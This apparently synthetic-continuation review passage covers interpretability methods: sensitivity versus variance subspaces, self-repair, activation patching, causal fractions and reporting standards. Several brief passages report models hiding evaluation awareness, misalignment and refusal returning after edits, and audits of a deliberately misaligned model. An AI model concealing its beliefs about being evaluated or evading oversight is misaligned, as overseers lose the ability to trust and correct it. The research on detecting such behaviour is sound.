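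The effect of a push also depends on its position in the prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity, but the direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last token.

### Sensitive subspaces and high-variance subspaces

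To find all the directions with high capacity, Shafran and Geva use the matrix

G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

The squared capacity of a direction v is vᵀGv. Moving the activations a small distance α along v changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½α²vᵀGv. The leading eigenvectors of G are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive, just as the leading eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, their principal components, are the directions in which the activations vary most.

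The effective number of sensitive dimensions was calculated as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of G. Its median was 23 in Qwen, 25 in Gemma, 30 in Mistral and 47 in Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones.

Sensitivity and variance can both be low-rank without lying in the same subspace. G depends on what later layers do with an activation, while the covariance matrix depends only on which activations occur. G also changes with context, while principal components are usually fixed for a whole dataset.

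The rest of an activation can still matter when its effective dimension is small, because the formula gives little weight to weak directions, even when there are many of them. With 20 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 of 0.01, the effective dimension is about 45, although the weak directions together account for a third of the total sensitivity. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, looked for a fixed set of dimensions that would work for all tokens. In six models, up to Qwen2.5-7B, next-token prediction needed 70% to 90% of the final layer's width to stay within 5% of the intact model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error). In GPT-2 small, 8 dimensions were enough for a third of tokens, while 39%, mostly rarer ones, needed more than 128.

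Quemy also compared the two kinds of subspace directly. In GPT-2 small's final layer, two directions account for 90% of the variance. The table shows how far the output distribution moved under pushes that were each 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Directions pushed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Eight most sensitive | 6.0 nats |
| Eight random | 0.56 nats |
| Eight with the most variance | 0.12 nats |

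The high-variance directions had less effect than random ones. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models, however, the subspaces with the most variance preserved predictions about as well as those with the most effect on the logits.

Sensitivity also depends on which layers read the activation. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, keeping the 64 directions that would most affect the logits if the model converted the activation to logits immediately gave a perplexity of 264, while keeping the 64 directions with the most variance gave 130. Layers 7 to 11 read this activation, and they amplify directions that would have little effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix alone.

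Angles are weaker evidence than interventions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the direction of the model's prediction and the main axes of variance in ten models, and found averages of 85 to 88 degrees. It proposes that models keep the two separate to protect the prediction from noise. But unrelated directions in spaces with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the angles don't show that training separated them.

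Vectors trained for their effect on behavior give clearer evidence. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Training favored low-variance directions, with only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length in the tenth of dimensions with the most variance, compared with about 10% for a random vector.

Training can also make a network more sensitive to the directions in which its activations vary most. Each step of gradient descent changes a layer's weights by a multiple of the input the layer just received, so the layer mainly learns to respond to directions that its inputs contain. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that a network's sensitivity aligned with its high-variance subspace during training. This may be why ranking by variance works in TabPFN, but nobody has tested this.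 Even with such alignment, the direction with the most variance need not be the one the network is most sensitive to, because a network can compensate for a weak signal with a large weight.

Shafran and Geva used the gap between the subspaces to improve steering with linear probes. They averaged G over examples and trained probes restricted to the 128 leading directions of the average. Steering with these probes beat steering with ordinary ones by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. As mentioned earlier, the restricted probes were slightly less accurate at detection. Plain difference-of-means directions often steered about as well as the restricted probes, so the method mostly fixes a weakness of probes.

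### Simple features take up more variance

A network can use two features equally and still give them very different shares of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with small networks trained to compute known functions. One network had 32 binary inputs and two separate outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including on new inputs.

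A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), found that the easy feature explained more than half of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%. With only the top two principal components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until it had at least four components. A researcher who plotted only the top two would see two clean clusters and miss the hard feature, which is half of what the network computes.

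The low-variance feature was still fully causal. Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along each feature's difference vector and could flip either output without changing the other. Flipping the hard output took a smaller push, as the first-order rule predicts when two features affect the output equally but one has less variance, because the output has to be more sensitive to the lower-variance feature.

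They found two main reasons for the imbalance:

- Networks learn simple features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap.
- A copied input has essentially one linear representation, but a network can compute an odd-or-even sum through several different intermediate steps. This spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. When the researchers counted all the input patterns relevant to the hard feature and also trained it first, the gap disappeared.

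Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than those present in 50%. This is partly because a feature that shifts the activation by a fixed vector has variance proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often the feature occurs. That product is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. In transformers, features that the model reported earlier in its output generally explained more variance than later ones.

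The bias toward simple features is common but not universal. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections favored shape over color, although they learned color faster. The fully trained simple networks slightly favored the hard feature when they were trained with a common optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The experiments used small networks trained on artificial tasks, so they show that the bias can occur, but not how much of the variance in a large language model it explains.

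Massive activations are another reason a direction can have high variance. Delisle and Tan compared Pythia-160M with untrained copies of the same architecture. In the untrained copies, the first principal component accounted for 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, its share rose from 5% at the embedding to 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. Training therefore created the dominant direction, but the final normalization reduced its share to 6% just before the model computed its token scores.

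### What recorded activations cannot determine

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recordings of activations and outputs, however many, generally cannot reveal the sensitivity without an intervention.

Suppose every recorded activation has x₂ = 0. The rules y = x₁ and y = x₁ + 100x₂ then fit the recordings equally well, but they predict completely different results for an edit that changes x₂. The proof generalizes this example. Let F be the true map from activations to outputs, V the subspace spanned by differences between recorded activations, and ζ any vector perpendicular to V. For some recorded activation x₀, define

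F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₀)

F′ gives the same output as F for every recorded activation. Any correlation, probe coefficient or statistical test calculated from the recordings is therefore the same for both. But an edit Δ has an additional effect of ζ·Δ under F′. If Δ has a component outside V, one can choose ζ to make that effect any size and either sign.

For example, the dormant unit h₂ in the three-unit network is zero on every natural input, so no recording could show that changing it affects the output.

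The result assumes that we know nothing else about F. Researchers with access to a model's weights can calculate its gradient or run the edit, so the limit applies only to methods that just observe the model. More recordings can help only if their span includes the direction of the edit. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven per group. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of a group's activations. The model might still produce an activation like the edited one on other prompts.

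Recorded activations can also be misleading within the range of values they cover. If two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but editing the first alone does not change the output.

The team tested how well probe coefficients predict effects, using sparse autoencoders on four models and eleven tasks. Among latents chosen from recordings, the median effect of a small push was only 3% to 5% of the size the probe implied. When the team ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the nonzero effects 91% to 97% of the time, while the probe did so 17% to 35% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which read only the last token. Many of the latents were active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over positions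 still overstated the effects.

### When sensitivity changes during an edit

Gradients also become less accurate for large edits. When Guo and colleagues pushed along a latent's direction by its largest observed activation, the gradient almost always predicted the right sign. At five times that strength, the prediction was off by more than half its size for most latents. The first-order rule uses the sensitivity at the starting point, but a large edit can move the activation to where the sensitivity is different.

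Sensitivity to one component can also depend on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this with four runs. Let Y(m, b) be the output when a component has the value m and the rest of the model has the value b, with 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. The interaction is

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

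The interaction is the difference between the effect of breaking the component and the effect of restoring it. It equals 1 if the output is the product m·b, as in the earlier logic circuit that needs both A and B.

The interaction provably depends on three quantities: how far the edit moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts should therefore give small interactions. In GPT-2 small, ranking attention heads by the effect of breaking them and by the effect of restoring them gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name-picking task, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it was less similar to the original. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low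 as 0.15.

Ablating more heads can do less damage than ablating fewer, because heads interact. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on the name task by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.7.

Patching one component at a time can miss such interactions entirely. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026), component A has the value a and feeds component B, whose value is b = ma + c. Suppose the output contains the term

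(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

where a₀ is A's original value. Patching A lets B recompute, so the second bracket is zero. Patching B leaves A at a₀, so the first bracket is zero. Only patching both reveals the term.

Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 tests on three language models, single patches always gave some evidence of the interactions considered, but much weaker evidence than changing both components together. In 171 of the tests, the mean-square signal from the predicted interaction was more than ten times as large when both components changed.

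Even if an experiment could have missed an interaction, that interaction may be small. Kadu and colleagues changed one head in the GPT-2 name circuit and measured how much a later head's effect changed. The median change was only 2.6% of the effect's usual size. This result is consistent with the low correlations between rankings, because those concern each head's interaction with the rest of the model, while this test covered a single pair of heads.

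### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because other components make up for its loss. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues) reported that ablating one attention layer often caused another to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

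Some self-repair comes from the final normalization and needs no backup component. Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream, and the normalization then scales up what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, enough to explain the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization might account for 30% of self-repair and doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

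Later work has made the compensation easier to find. On the GPT-2 name task, three heads write most of the signal for the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Eight backup heads compensate, and ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

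Gong and colleagues find such backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranking the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. However, the ranking requires knowing in advance which heads are the main ones.

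Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a later component already opposes the main one in the intact model, in proportion to the main component's signal. On their account, ablating the main component removes the signal that the later one opposes, so the compensating components do not switch on in response to damage.

For example, this can look like a backup when the main component adds s = 3 to the output and a later component adds 2 − 0.6s, which is 0.2.

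| What we remove | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 0 |
| Main component | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Later component | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 3.2 |

The later component looks unimportant when removed alone, and the main one looks less important than its direct contribution of 3. Removing both does 2.3 times as much damage as the two separate losses added together. Yet the later component follows the same linear rule throughout.

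To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the main signal in four models that judged statements as true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A component that switched on suddenly would not fit a straight line, but one whose response followed some other smooth curve might. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of ten heads followed the rule, and all seven opposed the main signal.

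In the true-or-false task, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. The two studies used different edits and tasks, so both figures could be right. The newer account has mainly been tested on one-token judgments and may not extend to longer answers.

Self-repair happens within a single run with fixed weights, unlike the return of refusal or misalignment after further training, which changes the weights.

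### Likely causes, case by case

More than one of the causes below can apply at once, and the evidence for them varies. In a few cases, researchers changed the suspected cause and the gap between variance and behavioral effect shrank or disappeared. In others, the explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it.

| Case | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders that explain 99.96% of the variance but miss a third of the rest | Massive activations put nearly all the variance on one direction | Strong: handling that direction separately reduces the error and stabilizes the rankings |
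| Small J-space part that controls what Claude reports | The lens selects directions by output sensitivity, not variance | Partial: why these directions have so little variance is unknown |
| Average fine-tuning change that leaves refusal in place | The effect depends on how the change varies between tokens | Partial: patching the whole activation works, but nobody has isolated the part responsible |
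| Misalignment that rises after removing a direction found in a code-trained model | Unknown | No comparison with a random direction |
| Misalignment that returns after blocking 20 latents | Further training uses other directions at the same layer | Strong, but mainly in one model |
| Refusal that returns while the weight edit stays in place | Training finds another route | Partial: the route is unknown |
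| Realized-or-paper direction with no clear effect on wagers | Unknown: low sensitivity, poor alignment or too weak a push | Nobody has measured the output's sensitivity to it |
| Moral framing that a probe can read but pretrained Gemma does not use | Unknown: no link to the judgment, or a question unsuited to an untuned model | Instruction tuning changed both |
| Steering vectors that reverse on some inputs | The effective direction varies with context | Partial: the measurements come from other concepts and prompts |
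| Learned subspaces with larger effects than the whole activation | The training loss rewards large effects, which the rest of the activation difference cancels | Strong: changing only the loss removes most of the excess at the last layer |
| GPT-2 heads whose removal barely changes the answer | Later heads compensate | Strong for compensation, less certain for how it works |
| High-variance directions that carry TabPFN's predictions | Variance and sensitivity overlap | Strong for the overlap, but why training produced it is unknown |
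| Small vectors that reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning | The model could already produce the rewarded outputs | Plausible but not tested directly |

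## What share of variance and of behavior a claim should report

A percentage supports a claim about a model only if readers know what it is a percentage of. Anthropic's researchers have published three figures for the coverage of their interpretability methods, each with a different denominator. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that sparse autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance of activations in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented graphs of how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, and 61% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, ran through features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote that such graphs gave them satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts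 they tried.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret. This newer figure is higher than all the earlier ones, but it measures something different from any of them.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Why a behavior could remain unexplained |
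|---|---|---|
| At least 65% | Squared deviation of one layer's activations from their average | The output may depend on the missing part |
| 61% | Influence along the paths of a graph, with attention patterns held fixed | The graph does not explain why the model attends where it does |
| About a quarter | Prompts that the researchers tried | Other prompts or stricter readers could give a different share |
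| 99–100% | Neurons in one layer | Every neuron counts equally, whatever its effect |

No formula converts one of these figures into another. A path share, for example, shrinks with every step of the path. Anything the features miss enters the graph as an error term, and a path counts as explained only if it can be traced from the output back to the input without ending at such a term. If features supply 90% of the influence at each of five steps, the path share is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The variance share at a single layer involves no such multiplication. A path share also does not determine whether a reader will find the explanation satisfying, since the missing 41% may or may not contain the step the reader wanted to understand.

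### One result, several denominators

Scores with the same name can also differ in their denominators. The "loss recovered" score described earlier can use either zeros or the average activation as its reference ablation. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss with the reconstruction | 0.20 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Rise in loss with zeros | 10 nats | 5 nats |
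| Rise in loss with the average activation | 4 nats | 4 nats |
| Loss recovered, relative to zeros | 98% | 97% |
| Loss recovered, relative to the average | 95% | 96% |

Whether layer A's or layer B's reconstruction looks better depends on the reference. For dictionaries at the same layer of the same model, changing the reference changes the scores but not their order, because the scores all have the same denominator.

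Reporting the rise in loss avoids having to choose a reference, but equal rises are not always equally serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Converting the loss into equivalent training compute addresses this, though Neel Nanda noted in the same discussion that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find.

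Normalization also matters when comparing activations. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* used a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations to look for the layer where fine-tuning had changed Llama-3.1-8B most. On raw activations, similarity was lowest at the last layer, mainly because a few coordinates had very large values. Once every coordinate was rescaled to the same spread, similarity was lowest at layer 13 of 32. An auditor would have intervened in a different part of the network depending on whether the activations were rescaled.

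When the reference effect is close to zero, no normalization gives a useful fraction. The pretrained Gemma model in the moral-framing study changed its answer by only 0.04 logits between framings, so an edit that moved it by 0.08 logits would have a causal fraction of 200%. Authors can avoid this confusion by reporting the numerator and denominator in their original units beside the fraction.

### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

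The most specific proposal for choosing a denominator comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz. They recommend three steps for any direction that someone patches:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence at the same layer. Use the larger effect as the reference, since some sites matter only in combination.
2. Divide the direction's effect by the reference. If the confidence interval of this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
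3. If the direction has a clear effect but the whole activation doesn't, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the edit with attention patterns held fixed, to see whether the direction works by changing where the model attends.

In the movie-review task, patching the learned direction at the word "cherished" had an effect of 0.86 T, where T is the effect of changing the whole review. Patching the whole activation there had an effect of only 0.102 T (95% interval 0.093 to 0.110). The direction's effect was therefore 8.5 times as large (interval 7.8 to 9.3), an excess of about 0.76 T. A reader given only the first figure could conclude that most of the information about the review's sentiment passes through this one word. Holding attention fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect, so a report should add that the direction worked mostly through attention.

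The sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very" gives an example of the third step. At its last word, at layer 12, a learned direction had an effect of 0.49 T, while patching the whole activation had an effect of at most 0.042 T. Holding attention fixed removed only 12% of the direction's effect, so the direction must have worked mainly through something other than changes in attention.

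The check takes little compute, with at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, and Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a library for it. It is also worth running on directions that nobody trained. In total across their sites, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole activation, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect. Patching along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect.

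The check compares only the sizes of effects, and it can miss an effect that needs three or more regions together. It also applies only to patching, and Tanyel and Ayvaz say that ablation and steering still need a comparable reference. Such a reference would matter for safety edits, because an edit trained to remove a harmful behavior might suppress it through a route that the model doesn't normally use and leave the usual route intact.

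### Standards for explaining a change in behavior

After fine-tuning, an auditor has to explain a difference between two models. In February 2026, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* proposed ten requirements for doing so. The auditor should measure both models in the same way, locate the change inside the network and connect it to the behavior. The explanation should hold across new prompts and training runs, and be specific to this round of fine-tuning. The auditor should also test it by intervention, find a way to reverse the change with little collateral damage, and determine when in training the change began. Each claim should be traceable to its data and code, and the report should separate correlations from causal evidence.

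The paper fills in an example report for Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the number of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 27 (29.0%) to 10 (10.8%). To check whether fine-tuning in general caused the drop, the researchers trained a placebo model the same way on correct medical advice. It recommended urgent care 36.6% of the time, not significantly more often than the original model.

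They then replaced the tuned model's activation at the third-to-last layer with the original model's at each step of the answer. This brought the number of urgent-care answers back up to 21:

causal fraction = (21 − 10) / (27 − 10) = 65%

The paper's interval for the recovery, 2.2 to 20.4 percentage points, corresponds to a causal fraction between 12% and 111%, even if we treat the original drop as exact. The fraction also depends on the measure. A language model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 5, giving the original model 3.57, the tuned model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73. By that measure, the patch recovered 110% of the loss. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, because the judge's score was not limited to emergencies.

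One of the controls is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper treats the lack of an increase in the placebo model's urgent-care rate as evidence that the patch acts specifically on the harmful change. But the same patch lowered that rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, almost exactly the original model's rate, so it may simply make any fine-tuned version behave more like the original.

A placebo can also prevent a false conclusion. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding "but it's probably something serious" to emergency prompts made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often. The clause made almost no difference to a version trained on bad medical advice. But a placebo model trained on creative writing did not respond significantly to it either, and the two tuned models did not differ significantly in how much they responded. Without the placebo, the results would have suggested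 that the medical data had made the model insensitive to such warnings.

Meeting these standards takes more work than the check against whole-state patching. It requires a matched placebo model, several training runs, and checkpoints saved during training. The example report does not establish when the change began because the researchers did not analyze intermediate checkpoints. Outside auditors who can only send prompts to a model can compare behavior, but they can't patch activations or find which layer the change is in.

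### Uncertainty in the average and spread across inputs

A report of an average effect needs an interval around the average, the spread of the effect across inputs, and the share of inputs on which the effect has the wrong sign. The interval can be narrow even when the effect varies widely from one input to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. For many connections, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error would be 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean, so the average would be known to within about 10%. On a single input, though, the effect could easily be half or one and a half times the average.

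The inputs also have to be independent for the interval to be right. The emergent-misalignment tests described earlier sample many answers to the same eight questions. If there are 50 answers to each question and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.2, the 400 answers carry as much information as

400 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 37

independent ones. Resampling whole questions instead of single answers gives a more honest interval. Tanyel and Ayvaz follow the same principle when they keep each pair of inputs together with its reversed copy.

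Uncertainty affects the structure of an explanation as well as its size. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection, average the scores over a dataset and keep the highest. Méloux and colleagues repeated this on 100 resampled datasets and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap over three models and three tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The overlap was about 0.79 on freshly generated datasets, so resampling may somewhat exaggerate the instability.

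Choices made during the analysis had larger effects. On a task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that involves naming a later year, two versions of the same method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections, only 3 of them shared. The circuits reproduced the model's output about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of inputs. The share of behavior a circuit reproduces therefore does not show that no other circuit would reproduce as much.

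Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets, which requires running the whole search at least 100 times. They studied only small models and simple tasks. Their overlap measure also gives negligible and essential connections the same weight, so a circuit could score below 0.8 even if its essential connections are stable.

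### Random directions, new prompts and side effects

The number of random directions limits how strong a comparison with them can be. A chosen direction that is no better than random would still have the larger effect in half of all comparisons with a single control. With k controls, its chance of having the largest effect is 1/(k + 1), so reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 controls. The edits to the activations should also have equal length. Ablating a random direction normally removes much less of the activation than ablating a high-variance one, which can make a high-variance direction look special because its edit is larger.

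Random directions test whether any edit of that size would have the same effect, but not whether a different meaningful direction would work as well. A better control for that is a direction computed the same way for an unrelated behavior, or from the same examples with shuffled labels.

The prompts used to find the direction and choose the layer and steering strength should be separate from those used to measure the effect. How different they should be depends on the claim. New questions in the same template can support a claim about that template, but a claim about refusal in general needs other wordings and topics, and free-form answers.

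Researchers also have to test the same edit on behaviors it should not change. Standard benchmarks can miss side effects, as Raj's results on grade-school math showed, so a report should name the tasks tested, including those where nothing changed.

### When a share of variance is enough

A plain variance score is attractive because it avoids all this work. Researchers can calculate it from recorded activations without choosing a behavior, writing test prompts or hiring a judge, so it doesn't depend on which behaviors they thought to test. A causal fraction does depend on that choice, and the two medical measures show how much it can change with the prompts and the scoring.

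Training for reconstruction can also produce useful tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training objective rewarded only accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings. Automated auditors also did better with the descriptions than without them on a test that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

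An explanation used for detection, then, doesn't need a causal fraction. But the evidence that these descriptions are useful comes from the audits, not from the reconstruction score. A variance share doesn't measure how many real cases a detector catches, how many false alarms it raises, or whether it still works on new kinds of input, so a report on a detector should give these separately.

Cammarata objects to reconstruction for a different reason, arguing that a network's neurons are already understandable and that methods that train a second model to reconstruct their activations usually ignore the original network. If that is right, an explanation in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error to report. Researchers would still have to show which neurons produce a given behavior and how much of it they account for.

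Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved away from full explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Neel Nanda and others, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

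One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate incidents where models behaved badly. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision.

These two uses need different evidence. A monitor for hidden reasoning can rely on a signal that merely accompanies the reasoning, as long as it does so reliably. An investigator who claims that some factor caused a decision has to show that the decision changes when that factor does. Neither use requires explaining a fixed percentage of the model.

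### A sample report

Suppose researchers find a direction for deference in a chat model with 32 layers. The model often retracts a correct answer when the user objects, but rarely does so when the user replies with a neutral follow-up. This example and all its numbers are invented. Ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals that treat the reference effect as exact.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Layer 18, last token of the prompt |
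| Choice of direction | Difference of means over 400 pairs of prompts; layer chosen on 100 others |
| Test prompts | 200 new questions with new wording, each followed by an objection or a neutral reply |
| Variance share | 62% of the squared length of the activation change; 8% of its variance after subtracting the average change |
| Ablation share | Retractions after an objection fall from 96 to 60, compared with 8 after a neutral reply: 41% (26–56%) |
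| Transfer share, relative to the whole activation | 1.4 of 3.5 logits: 40% (31–49%) |
| Transfer share, relative to the full difference between prompts | 1.4 of 5.0 logits: 28% (22–34%) |
| Spread across prompts | Standard deviation of 2.1 logits; wrong sign on 50 of 200 prompts |
| Random controls | 20 directions with edits of equal length: at most 6 fewer retractions and a transfer of at most 0.2 logits |
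| Second measure of behavior | Ablation removes 33% (20–46%) of the increase in a judge's deference score |
| Side effects | The model accepts valid corrections 9 percentage points less often (4–14); no clear change in math accuracy |
| Remainder after ablation | 52 of the 88 extra retractions, or 59% |

The ablation share divides the 36 retractions that disappeared by the 88 that the objection had added:

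(96 − 60) / (96 − 8) = 36/88 = 41%

Forty-four prompts stopped producing a retraction and 8 started, for a net drop of 36. The standard error of this change is √(44 + 8 − 36²/200) ≈ 6.7 retractions, which gives the interval of 26% to 56%.

For the transfer test, the researchers copied activations from the run with the objection into the run with the neutral reply. They measured the change in the logit difference between a first word that retracts the answer and one that keeps it. They also patched everything at the site except the direction, so that the report could divide up the full effect of the objection:

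| Part of the effect | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The direction alone | 1.4 | 28% |
| The rest of the activation alone | 1.7 | 34% |
| Extra effect when both change together | 0.4 | 8% |
| Not reproduced by patching this site | 1.5 | 30% |

So the unexplained 72% has two main sources. The researchers would look for further directions at layer 18 to account for the 1.7 logits. They would have to patch other token positions, where later layers can still read the neutral reply, to account for the 1.5.
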